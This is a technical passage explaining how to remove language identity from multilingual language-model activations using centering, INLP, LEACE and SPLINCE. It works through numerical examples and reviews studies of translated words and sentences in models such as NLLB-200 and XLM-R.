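If the researcher has the same sentences in every language, she can cancel their content before looking for directions. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* relies on the hypothesis that differences between translations come mainly from how the model encodes the language. It averages a translated corpus within each language and subtracts the average over all languages. The researcher can also work sentence by sentence, subtracting the average over all translations of a sentence from each translation, which leaves λ_ℓ + ε in the additive model. She then takes the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) as U.

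Translated sentences avoid differences in topic between corpora, but their principal components reflect the residual ε as well as the language part λ. In NLLB-200, the residual for single words is slightly larger than the language part, so a leading component may describe the quirks of individual translations. The first k − 1 components aren't guaranteed to span the differences between the language means, so a researcher should check that the means are equal after removing those components.

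Standard software can also miss the language offset if she has only two languages and uses the differences between paired translations directly. Most routines for principal components first subtract the average from the data. In the example, both Swahili-minus-English differences are (0, 2), so the subtraction leaves only zeros. With real sentences, the routine would instead return directions from whatever variation remains. She can avoid this by turning off the subtraction.

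### Repeated removal of classifier directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, find the directions by training classifiers. They developed their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to remove gender from word vectors, where deleting a few hand-picked directions such as "he" minus "she" had left much of the information in place. For languages it would work as follows:

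1. Train a linear classifier to predict the language.
2. Project the activations so that nothing remains along the classifier's weight vectors.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none can beat guessing the most common language.

With two languages, each round removes one dimension. In the gender experiment, 35 rounds lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 100% to 49.3%. INLP is designed to stop only linear classifiers, and a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

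INLP can remove more than necessary because a good classifier direction is often not the direction between the class means. In the example, the best classifier has direction (−1, 1). It subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives 1 for every Swahili review and −1 for every English one. Removing this direction moves the Swahili points to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the English points to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The means still differ, so a second classifier can beat a constant guess. Removing the second direction as well moves all four points to zero, which also removes the sentiment information.

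Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, but INLP can still delete many of them. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP on an English BERT model to remove 18 part-of-speech labels. This deleted 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions for the same task.

For two classes, removing the difference between their means is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

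Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that the protection holds over a whole dataset but may fail within part of it. For example, a classifier might be unable to predict gender across all professions but able to do so among nurses. Centering and LEACE have the same weakness, since the language means could be equal over all reviews but differ among the negative ones. Ravfogel and colleagues address the problem by training each round's classifier on texts from a single randomly chosen class, such as one profession.

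### LEACE

Fitting LEACE also requires labelled texts, but applying it requires no labels. Belrose and colleagues represent each text's language as a vector z, with a 1 for that language and a 0 for every other. The matrix Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the activation's entries and those of z. Its column for language ℓ is the share of texts in that language times λ_ℓ, so the columns span the language subspace.

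A matrix P makes the language means equal exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, which means that it sends every offset to zero. Many matrices do this, including the orthogonal projection above. LEACE uses one that minimises the mean squared change to the activations:

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺W

The superscript ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The formula has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations. Subtract their overall mean m and multiply by W, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ_XX. Every direction in which the activations vary now has a variance of 1, and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
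2. Find the part to remove. In the whitened space, the language offsets lie in the span of WΣ_XZ. Multiplying by (WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺ picks out the part of each activation in that span.
3. Unwhiten that part by multiplying it by W⁺, and subtract it from the original activation.

The corrected activation is h' = m + P(h − m), and it has at most k − 1 fewer dimensions for k languages.

Whitening reduces the damage because the coordinates of real activations are correlated, so the remaining ones can help restore some of what the projection deletes. In the example, the offsets lie in the second coordinate, so LEACE has to discard it, but it can replace it with a prediction from the first. The second coordinate is the first plus or minus 1, so the best prediction is the first coordinate itself, and (1, 2) becomes (1, 1).

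LEACE matches centering in the example only because the two coordinates together reveal the language exactly. If the second coordinate also contained random noise with a variance of 1, the mean squared change would be 1 for centering, 2 for LEACE and 3 for projection.

The relationship between the three methods is easiest to see with two languages. Let δ be the difference between their means. If Σ_XX has an inverse, LEACE becomes

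h' = h − δ · [δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(h − m)] / [δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ]

All three methods move an activation along δ, but by different amounts. Centering moves every activation from a given language by the same amount. Projection removes each activation's entire component along δ. LEACE uses the whole activation to estimate how far to move it.

Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. They compared LEACE with an orthogonal projection that removed the same directions. The prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal projection. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Their orthogonal version also left out the correction for the mean, so whitening may not explain the whole gap. Part of speech may also matter more to the model than language identity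 does.

LEACE can make activations longer, which an orthogonal projection can't. In some layers, the activations grew until the computation failed, so Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with the orthogonal projection. LEACE also requires estimating Σ_XX, which is hard with a small sample. With a thousand reviews and 3,072 dimensions, some linear score will almost certainly identify the language of every review in the sample, even if only by chance. On those reviews, LEACE then gives the same result as centering, but it may work poorly on new ones.

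### Centering as LEACE with labels

Belrose and colleagues also derive an "oracle" version of LEACE, which uses the label of each text when correcting it:

h' = h − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − z̄)

Here Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels and z̄ is their average. The paper shows that this is what remains after a linear regression of the activations on the labels, plus a constant that preserves the overall mean.

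When the labels are one-hot, as they are here, the result is per-language centering with the grand mean added back. The paper doesn't say so, but the algebra is short. Put the language offsets into the columns of a matrix Λ. The offsets average to zero over the texts, so Σ_XZ = ΛΣ_ZZ. The formula therefore subtracts Λ(z − z̄), which is just λ_ℓ for a text in language ℓ. (If the languages have unequal numbers of texts, the overall mean and the offsets have to be weighted accordingly.)

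Centering is the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the language means equal. LEACE is the smallest such edit possible with a single linear map and a constant shift when the language label isn't available.

However, centering can make language easier for a nonlinear classifier to identify. EleutherAI, the research group where some of the work on LEACE was done, warns about this in a blog post on the oracle version and advises against training deep networks on that version's output. For example, a coordinate might be 1 in 30% of English texts and 60% of Swahili texts, and 0 in the rest. Before centering, a single value gives little information about the language. After centering, the English values are −0.3 and 0.7, and the Swahili values are −0.6 and 0.4. Both means are now 0, but each value occurs in only one language, so any single value is enough to identify the language.

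### How projection changes contrast directions

Projection and LEACE, unlike centering, can change a contrast direction within one language. Suppose the sentiment direction is (1, 2) in English and (1, −2) in Swahili. Their cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. If the second axis is the language subspace, projection removes it and both directions become (1, 0), so their cosine becomes 1.

A perfect score is less impressive here than it looks, since any two nonzero vectors on a single axis have a cosine of 1 or −1. With more dimensions, the cosine can move either way. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.4, each with 30% of its squared length in the language subspace. After projection, the cosine is

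- 0.14 if the removed parts were identical,
- 0.57 if they were at right angles,
- 1 if they were opposite.

In a contrast made within one language, the language offset has already cancelled, so anything that projection removes must come from the concept part or the residual. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) apply LEACE to text embeddings with language as the label. They likewise warn that LEACE can alter the part that carries the content.

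Projection is more useful when language has leaked into the contrast. In the earlier example where half of one class's answers were in English, the leak lowered the cosine with the true concept direction to 0.55. The leaked part lies entirely in the language subspace, so projection removes it and restores the cosine to 1 if the concept has no component in that subspace.

Before projecting, the researcher can compute ‖Uᵀu‖²/‖u‖², the fraction of a contrast u's squared length that projection will delete. For 30 languages, the language subspace has at most 29 dimensions, so in a model with 3,072 dimensions a random direction would have about 1% of its squared length there. If her sentiment direction has 30% there, projection will change it substantially. It is also worth repeating the comparison with a random subspace of the same size, as Belrose and colleagues did.

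She can't tell from any of this whether the cosine of −0.6 or the cosine of 1 better describes the model, because two different explanations would produce the same cosines. Perhaps the second axis represents formality, and her positive English reviews happen to be formal while the Swahili ones are casual. The axis is then irrelevant to sentiment, and removing it reveals a shared sentiment direction. Or perhaps the axis represents how directly a reviewer expresses approval, and the model encodes this as part of sentiment in both languages but in opposite directions. Removing the axis then deletes a real difference in meaning.

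## How the corrections can delete concept content

All of these corrections require the researcher to estimate each language's mean from texts. If the Swahili texts are more positive than the English ones, a correction that attributes the whole difference between the means to language will also remove some sentiment.

### Unequal shares of positive examples

Take the most lopsided of the earlier constructed cases. Languages A and B have equal amounts of text, but 90% of the texts in A are positive and only 10% of those in B. The concept difference μ₊ − μ₋ has length 1, the language difference λ_A − λ_B has length 3, and they are at right angles. If p_A and p_B are the shares of positive texts, the estimated means differ by

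h̄_A − h̄_B = (λ_A − λ_B) + (p_A − p_B)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The last term is sentiment, and here its length is 0.8. More text of the same kind doesn't remove it, because the averages converge on this mixture. Averaging removes variation around a language's own average, but that average stays in the language's mean. Libovický and colleagues' assumption that whatever varies between sentences averages out of the mean is therefore only partly right.

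The table shows where each group lies along the sentiment direction before and after per-language centering.

| Group (constructed) | Share of the language's texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Negative, A | 10% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Positive, B | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Negative, B | 90% | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Within each language, positive and negative texts are still 1 apart. But in the pooled data, the positive texts now average 0.18 and the negative ones −0.18, so the pooled contrast is only 0.36. If positive and negative texts are equally common overall, the contrast shrinks to 1 − (p_A − p_B)² of its original length. With positive shares of 60% and 40%, it would shrink by only 4%.

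Centering still improves the direction of the pooled contrast, raising its cosine with the true concept from 0.38 to 1. But the contrast's length is wrong by almost a factor of three, which matters if it is used to decide how strongly to steer a model. Centering also makes a threshold at zero less accurate, because 90% of the texts now lie 0.1 from zero instead of 0.5. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the accuracy of a sentiment probe with this threshold drops from 95% to 67%.

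Centering also removes the real difference in sentiment between the languages. Before centering, texts in A had an average sentiment of 0.4 and texts in B −0.4. Afterwards both averages are zero, so nobody could tell from the corrected activations that A's texts were more positive. If the researcher subtracts the same means from new texts with equal shares of both classes, the corrected averages are −0.4 for A and 0.4 for B, although the texts themselves have the same average sentiment in both languages.

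She can avoid this by computing class-balanced means. In each language, she averages the positive texts and the negative texts separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. The midpoints differ only by λ_A − λ_B, so centering on them keeps both the full contrast and the difference in prevalence. This requires labeled examples of both classes in every language. With parallel text, she needs no labels, because translations of the same reviews have the same share of positives in each language.

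Class-balanced means leave language partly predictable. In this example, knowing a text's sentiment is enough to guess its language correctly 90% of the time. Linear erasure requires the languages to have equal means on the texts at hand, so it can't preserve a real difference in average sentiment. Reducing language prediction to chance here therefore also means removing the sentiment difference.

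### Why a weak language signal makes projection worse

Projecting out h̄_A − h̄_B does more damage when the languages differ less. Write L for the length of the language difference and s for p_A − p_B. The share of the concept vector's length that survives is

L / √(L² + s²)

The direction she removes is only partly language, so some of the language difference also survives and shows up again in texts with equal shares of both classes. The table gives both quantities for s = 0.8.

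| Length of language difference (constructed) | Concept length left | Language difference left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 26% |
| 1 | 78% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 95% |

At a length of 0.5, projection removes almost half of the concept but only 15% of the language difference. The remaining concept vector also points in a different direction, with a cosine of 0.53 with the original. At a length of 3, the same imbalance has little effect.

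Some current models may be close to the weak end. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) compares two mean vectors from *multilingual-e5-large-instruct*, a model that turns texts into vectors for tasks such as search. One is the mean over 10,000 English Wikipedia sentences, and the other is the mean over 100,000 sentences in ten languages. They have a cosine of 0.973 and lengths of 0.849 and 0.843, so they are about 0.20 apart. English's own offset is therefore small compared with what all the languages share, though it may not be small compared with every concept.

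People apply language corrections to models of this kind. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of multilingual search, uses per-language centering as a baseline on the closely related *multilingual-e5-large* and two other models. Before projecting, it helps to compare the length of the language difference with that of the concept contrast within one language, and to measure the share of the contrast's squared length that lies in the language subspace. That share is 7% in the top row of the table and 72% in the third, whereas a random direction in a large model would have almost none of its squared length there.

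### Language means from different topics

Two collections of text can differ in topic as well as sentiment. Suppose a researcher estimates the Swahili mean from Bible translations, because she has plenty of them, and the English mean from product reviews. The difference between the means then reflects religion as well as language. If the topic part has length 2 and the language part length 3, projection leaves 83% of the length of a direction for religious content. With 30 languages from 30 differently composed corpora, the subspace can contain up to 29 such mixtures.

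Centering wouldn't change contrasts within Swahili, but it would subtract a religious component from every Swahili product review. This would make the reviews look unusually secular next to their English translations and change the cosines between raw centroids.

Xie and colleagues recognise that language means can capture meaning as well as language identity. They remove only the directions in which the means differ, which protects a topic that is equally common in every language, but not one that is more common in some. In French, removing the third dimension hurt results with web text and helped slightly with Wikipedia. Differences in content between the two sources' means could explain this, but they didn't test that.

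A related method, language information removal (LIR), is more prone to this problem. It deletes the leading directions of each language's own activations without checking whether other languages share them. If a set of reviews varies mostly between positive and negative, LIR could easily delete sentiment. Xie and colleagues warn that such methods can lose meaning without careful tuning. In their tests, removing about 15 directions worked best for matching translated sentences, but removing only one worked best for finding answers in a mixed-language pool.

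The best protection is to compute each language's mean from parallel text, or at least from the same kind of text in every language. But matched text is scarce, and small samples give noisy means. If reviews scatter by 10 units, as in the earlier noise example, then with 400 reviews per language, the error in the difference between two means has a squared length of 0.5. If the true language difference has length 0.5, its squared length is 0.25, so two thirds of what projection removes is noise.

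Sampling error in the means is largest in the directions along which activations vary most, and those may well carry the content. Deleting a direction that contains this error can therefore do more harm than deleting one random direction out of thousands, which usually does little. Estimating the means twice, from separate halves of the text, shows how much of the removed direction is stable.

### Concepts that only some languages mark

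No choice of corpus fixes the problem for a concept found only in some languages. Japanese and Korean have honorific verb forms, which a speaker can use to show respect for the person discussed. English can express respect, but it has no matching verb forms. Honorific verb forms might appear in 30% of the sentences in a Japanese corpus, but they appear in none of the sentences in an English one, and there are no English examples to add to balance the two.

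*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) describes multilingual embeddings as a mixture of meaning and "language-correlated structure", and honorifics are both. The additive model puts the average level of honorifics in Japanese into λ_Japanese and the differences between sentences into μ and ε, but this split doesn't determine whether honorifics should count as meaning or as language structure.

The corrections affect grammatical gender slightly differently. French nouns are masculine or feminine, while English nouns have no grammatical gender. If the French sample has equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns, the contrast between them contributes nothing to the French mean, so centering or projection can leave it intact. But having a gender at all is common to all the French nouns and does contribute to the mean, so the corrections will tend to remove it.

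It makes more sense to compute the means and compare such a concept using only the languages that have it. A researcher could leave out English and test whether Japanese and Korean share an honorific direction. To include English, she would need to choose a counterpart, such as formal address, which is a different concept.

### Centering over too few concepts

Centered vectors must sum to zero. If the researcher centers each language using only the concepts that she wants to compare, the arithmetic creates opposites. With two concepts, a and b, the centroids in one language become

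(h̄_a − h̄_b)/2 and (h̄_b − h̄_a)/2

If a language's mean is computed from only two concepts, subtracting it leaves two vectors with a cosine of −1, however similar the concepts are. "Water" and "tea" become exact opposites, as do "water" and "justice". For K unrelated concept vectors of equal length, the expected cosine after subtraction is about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts, −0.1 for eleven and −0.01 for the 101 in Mathewson's list.

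The same constraint affects comparisons between languages. With two concepts, if "water" in English and "water" in Swahili have a cosine of 0.4 after centering, then "water" in English and "tea" in Swahili must have a cosine of −0.4. Reporting both as evidence counts the same number twice. With K concepts, the dot products between a concept in one language and the other concepts in another language average exactly −1/(K − 1) times its dot product with the same concept in that language.

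Centering also removes whatever the chosen concepts share. If the set contains only joy, anger and fear, the language mean includes what they share as emotions, so subtracting it removes that content from each concept. Taking the means from a broader set of similar texts avoids most of this. If the set has to stay small, the baseline cosine for K concepts is −1/(K − 1), not zero.

### Classifiers that use the wrong feature

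Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the directions that successive classifiers rely on, can delete sentiment even when the language means contain none. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier may use a feature it doesn't need. They proved this in a setting meant to be as favourable as possible, where the label to remove and the label to keep have separate coordinates, and the unwanted label's coordinate is enough to predict that label correctly for every example.

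Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose four groups of reviews have these language and sentiment coordinates (constructed):

- Swahili reviews at (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- English reviews at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The language coordinate alone separates the languages, with the nearest reviews at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The nearest Swahili reviews are positive and the nearest English ones are negative, so giving sentiment the same weight as language moves every review to a distance of 1.41. The classifier therefore learns this combined direction, and projecting it out shortens both the sentiment direction and the language direction to 71% of their original lengths.

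If the four groups are equally large, sentiment and language are uncorrelated in this example. The language means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so projecting out their difference would remove language and leave sentiment intact, and the damage comes entirely from using the classifier's direction instead.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that later rounds of INLP can't undo the damage from the first round. Each round that removes a new direction shrinks the activations further, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

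They then tested INLP on trained models, using three real datasets and a synthetic one. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted label was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". In two sets of tweets, the unwanted label was the author's gender or race. None of the labels they removed was a language. They varied κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the unwanted label agree, where 0.5 means no correlation.

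As a control, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier only on examples with a single value of the unwanted label, so that it had no reason to use that label, and then froze it. A working removal method would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. INLP reduced it to random guessing on MultiNLI at every κ above 0.5, and to below 60% on the tweets. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster when the labels were more strongly correlated.

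Stopping INLP early wasn't safe either, because it mixed the task feature with the one it was meant to remove. In the synthetic data, the task was to detect number words and the unwanted label was sentence length. At κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall in iteration 27. By then, changing a sentence's length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal started.

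Researchers can test whether a language correction damages sentiment information by training a sentiment classifier on English alone, freezing it, and applying the correction to English text. A constant shift in the classifier's scores is harmless because resetting the threshold fixes it. But if the classifier gets worse at ranking positive reviews above negative ones, the correction has damaged sentiment information.

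Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes fixed representations, and their experiments cover only INLP and adversarial training, in which the model learns to defeat a classifier for the unwanted label. They conjecture that other methods based on such classifiers fail in similar ways. Centering and LEACE use means and covariances, so the max-margin result doesn't apply to them, but they will still remove some sentiment if the means contain it. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) say that INLP introduces random modifications. They propose replacing it with LEACE or with mean projection, which projects out the difference between the class means.

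As another remedy, Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted label. For language, the obvious choice is a text and its translation. They caution that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they capture every aspect of the label.

### Erasure that preserves a chosen concept

LEACE changes the activations as little as possible overall, but small changes can still fall on the concept that matters. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the matrix P that changes the activations least while satisfying

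PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Here Z is the label to erase, such as language, and Y is the label to keep, such as toxicity. The condition on Z is the same as in LEACE and makes the mean activations equal across languages. The condition on Y leaves the covariance between activations and toxicity unchanged. A solution exists only if no part of that covariance lies entirely within the directions to be erased.

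Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on toxic and non-toxic comments in English, German and French. They fine-tuned a multilingual E5 model to detect toxicity, erased language from its final embeddings, and trained a new logistic regression on the result. They varied how strongly toxicity correlated with English in the training data and used a test set in which the two were uncorrelated. In a parallel experiment, they erased gender from biographies while trying to preserve information about whether the person was a professor. They averaged the results over five runs for toxicity and three for the biographies. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the alternatives on benchmarks including the biographies.

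They expected SPLINCE's advantage to grow as toxicity and English became more closely linked, because the covariances with the two labels then point in more similar directions, so erasing one removes more of the other. SPLINCE keeps all of the covariance with toxicity by design. But when toxicity is correlated with English, part of that covariance comes from language, and losing that part does no damage. In the 90/10 review example, a perfect correction would remove only the language part, leaving 15% of the squared length of the covariance with sentiment.

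For the same reason, SPLINCE needs care when the aim is to compare directions. In the review example, the covariance with sentiment points along the pooled contrast, which has a cosine of only 0.38 with the true concept. SPLINCE would preserve that contrast, including its language component. Preserving the average of the contrasts computed within each language would be better, and the same algebra allows this.

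SPLINCE also can't recover information that erasure has destroyed. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever projection is used, as long as the deleted directions are the same. SPLINCE can make a difference when the new classifier is regularized, as in their experiments, or when the rest of the model stays frozen. If the estimated language difference partly reflects sentiment, correcting the means matters more than choosing between LEACE and SPLINCE.

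### Shuffling the concept labels

A permutation test estimates what cosine to expect when the labels are unrelated to the concept. The researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels separately within the English and Swahili reviews, so each language keeps its original number of positives. She then repeats the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the correction, and records the cosine. Doing this a thousand times gives a distribution to compare with the cosine from the real labels.

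Shuffling labels within each language keeps any language leak in place. In the 90/10 case, pooled directions for two unrelated concepts had a cosine of 0.85. With enough text, shuffling within each language would give a cosine close to 1, because only the language part would remain, so the 0.85 is not evidence of a shared concept. Shuffling across languages would remove the imbalance and make the 0.85 look like such evidence.

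For translated reviews, she should also try giving each translation the same shuffled label as its original. Even an arbitrary split of the reviews can produce similar directions in both languages, because each side of the split has the same content in both. The sentiment directions need to agree more closely across languages than the directions from arbitrary splits do.

If the data contain only one centroid per concept, a researcher can instead shuffle the concept names in one language. Five concepts allow 120 arrangements, but with two concepts there are only two, so the p-value can't fall below one half.

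If the real cosine is no higher than the shuffled ones, the languages may not share the concept, or the correction may have deleted it. The frozen English classifier helps to tell these apart, and a researcher can run the same check with a classifier trained only on Swahili.

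## Measurements on matched words and sentences before and after centering

Studies of translated words and sentences avoid most of these sampling problems because every language's sample has the same content. A researcher can subtract each language's mean and measure how much closer the translations of a concept become.

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Mathewson's study of NLLB-200. It uses words in 135 languages for 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a standard inventory of basic vocabulary such as "water", "night" and "louse". Mathewson gave the model each word twice, once alone and once in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river." In both cases, he averaged the last-layer activations of only the word's own tokens.

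### How much of the variation is language

The additive model splits the squared distance from the grand mean into three shares.

| Source of variation | Word alone | English carrier sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Residual | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The residual is larger than the language offset in both columns, and about eight times as large in the carrier sentence. Two translations of a concept differ only in their offsets and residuals, so centering can remove about 46% of the squared distance between them for words alone and about 11% in the carrier sentence.

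Language has a much smaller share in the carrier sentence because the surrounding English words are the same for every language. Testing only the carrier sentence might have suggested that this encoder hardly represents language. The carrier sentence is also a strange input because it is mostly English, with one foreign word, but has a tag that marks it as Korean, for example. Single words are not very natural either, and Mathewson recommends that future studies use parallel sentences written in each language.

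The offsets of 135 languages could spread over 134 dimensions, but for words alone, the top ten directions account for 66.6% of their variance. For the concept parts, the top ten directions account for only 40.1%. Projecting out the top ten offset directions would therefore remove about two thirds of the variance between language means.

### The between-to-within ratio

Mathewson's main measure is the ratio of two average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine). The numerator is the average distance between the centroids of different concepts, and the denominator is the average distance between translations of the same concept. A higher ratio means that translations cluster more tightly relative to the gaps between concepts.

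| Activations | Word alone | English carrier sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Global centering | 1.76 | not reported |
| Per-language centering | 2.46 | 2.69 |

Removing the language offsets explains only part of the rise from 1.15 to 2.46, a factor of 2.14, though Mathewson attributes all of it to that step. Subtracting a language's mean also removes the grand mean, which accounts for a factor of 1.53 by itself. The language offsets account for the remaining factor of 1.40, which is still substantial. This factor corresponds to the drop in average distance between translations from 0.574 after global centering to 0.411 after per-language centering.

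Multiplying each ratio by its denominator gives a distance between concept centroids of 1.01 in both cases, so the numerator does not change in this second step. The sum-to-zero constraint produces this distance for 101 otherwise unrelated vectors of similar length, because their average cosine is −0.01. After centering, the ratio is therefore 1.01 divided by the distance between translations.

As a baseline, Mathewson shuffled the concept names separately in each language, so "water" in one language might be paired with "louse" in another. The ratio was then 1.01. The same constraint explains this, since the centroids are still 1.01 apart and mismatched words are about 1 apart.

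The raw activations separated the concepts much better than chance, and centering made an existing pattern clearer. He concludes that the raw activations barely separate the concepts because he compares their ratio of 1.15 with this baseline, which is misleading because 1.01 is the baseline for centered activations. In raw activations, each shuffled centroid would average 135 mostly unrelated words and end up close to the grand mean, so the centroids would be almost identical and the ratio would be close to zero.

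### Scripts, languages and layers

Shared spelling can't explain why translations cluster. Mathewson recalculated the distance between translations using only pairs of languages with different scripts, such as Russian and Polish. With this distance, per-language centering raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.60 for words alone and from 2.47 to 2.94 for words in the carrier sentence.

The 2.60 for pairs with different scripts is higher than the 2.46 for all pairs, which means that languages with different scripts were slightly closer than average. This is a little surprising, but the mix of languages may explain it. Many smaller languages use the Latin script, and in Mathewson's data the 95 lower-resource languages were further from the rest (an average distance of 0.30) than the 40 high-resource ones (0.24).

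The choice of languages can affect the ratio more than centering does. Mathewson measured how the geometry develops across the encoder's 12 layers for a subset of 39 languages, using only the carrier sentence. In the last layer, the centered ratio was 4.01 for these languages and 2.69 for all 135, with the same concepts, sentence and correction. Centering raised the ratio for all 135 languages only from 2.25 to 2.69.

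The average raw cosine between translations rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. The centered ratio rose most steeply at the seventh layer and was still rising slightly at the end, from 3.89 to 4.01. Translations moved apart in the last layer, but different concepts moved apart slightly more in proportion. The last layer would seem to separate concepts less well across languages if judged by the raw cosine alone.

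Some of the rise may come from the English sentence rather than shared meaning. A layer-by-layer measurement of words alone would help separate the two, but Mathewson reports only the carrier-sentence version.

### What the residual contains

In a given language, "man" and "woman" tend to deviate from their multilingual averages in similar directions, so these residuals are not pure noise. Mathewson compared the residuals of the two words in each of 15 related pairs, with each word given alone, and found an average cosine of 0.23. For seven unrelated pairs, such as "tree" and "red", the average was −0.01, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one.

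The displacement that the two residuals share cancels in a contrast direction, but this reduces the difference between them only modestly. If the residuals have equal lengths, a cosine of 0.23 makes the squared length of their difference 23% smaller than it would be for unrelated residuals.

Translations matched much better for some concepts than for others. After global centering and removing three leading principal components, the average cosine between translations in the carrier sentence was 0.91 for "night" and 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77, while pronouns and words such as "this" averaged 0.45. Languages divide up pronouns differently, and some have separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and one that doesn't.

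Other differences have less to do with meaning. English "bark" can mean a tree's covering or a dog's sound, and a word presented alone gives the model no context for choosing between them. Tokenization also affects the results. Concrete nouns from the Swadesh list matched better across languages than other concrete nouns, but this advantage disappeared once Mathewson accounted for the number of tokens per word (1.73 on average for the Swadesh nouns and 2.21 for the others). A large residual alone is therefore not evidence that a concept's meaning differs between languages.

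All of these results come from one 600-million-parameter model distilled from a larger translation system. Training strongly pushes its encoder to represent translations similarly, because the decoder has to produce any of 200 languages from the encoder's output. A chat model learns mainly by predicting the next token, so it has to keep track of the language it is writing in. These results therefore don't establish how chat models represent concepts.

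### Shared patterns in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, studied 196 Swadesh concepts in 81 languages using two encoders trained for general language modelling, multilingual BERT and the large version of XLM-R. For each language, they subtracted the mean over the chosen concepts, then ranked the 19,110 cosine distances between pairs of concepts. Their dissimilarity score is 1 minus the correlation between two languages' rankings.

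The average dissimilarity was 0.910 in multilingual BERT and 0.932 in XLM-R, which correspond to correlations of about 0.09 and 0.07. Agreement was highest for a "socio-cultural" group that included numerals, colours, time and properties, with correlations of about 0.13 and 0.08. It was lowest for nature and motion, at about 0.08 and 0.02.

These correlations are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times within each language and group. In both models, and under two ways of grouping the concepts, the real labels gave more agreement than any shuffle. Shuffling also preserves the sum-to-zero constraint that centering imposes, which is useful because they centered each group separately and the smallest had only 21 concepts.

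The results appear to differ sharply from those for NLLB-200, but the two studies measure different things. Most of the 19,110 pairs consist of unrelated concepts, and even a small residual can change the order of their distances. When that happens, a word's nearest match in another language could still be its translation. The low correlations may also be partly due to taking representations of isolated words from the last layer, where these models prepare to predict missing tokens. Wang and colleagues give no uncentered figures in their main text, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

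More distantly related languages had less similar patterns in every group of concepts. This could reflect real differences in how the languages organise meaning, but it could also reflect differences in spelling and tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated relatedness from the similarity of word forms in core vocabulary, which overlaps with their word list, so the languages they count as closely related tend to spell these words similarly and share tokens. Mathewson's check on languages with different scripts would be worth repeating here.

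### Outlier dimensions in sentence retrieval

Before these studies, Hämmerl and colleagues tested how much anisotropy interferes with matching translated sentences. They focused on outlier dimensions, which are individual coordinates whose values are consistently far larger than the others. In XLM-R, one such dimension accounts for most of the cosine similarity between random sentences.

They removed this coordinate and then tried broader corrections, each time searching for English translations of Tatoeba sentences in 36 languages.

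| Activations | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| XLM-R, unchanged | 50.4% |
| XLM-R, largest outlier removed | 53.0% |
| XLM-R, 18 large dimensions removed | 60.1% |
| XLM-R, whitened | 70.0% |
| Sentence model trained on translated text | 85.2% |

Removing the coordinate that dominated the cosine raised accuracy by less than three points. A large shared component raises the cosines of right and wrong candidates alike, so it can greatly inflate the scores without changing their order much. Whitening, which adjusts every direction, was far more effective.

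Low anisotropy doesn't guarantee that languages are aligned. After whitening, random pairs of sentences in XLM-R had an average cosine of almost exactly zero, but XLM-R still found many fewer translations than the sentence model, which was more anisotropic. In two-dimensional plots of the unmodified XLM-R activations, Arabic and Bengali sentences were almost completely separate from their English translations. The Bengali sentences also formed a different shape from the English ones, which subtracting a mean can't correct.

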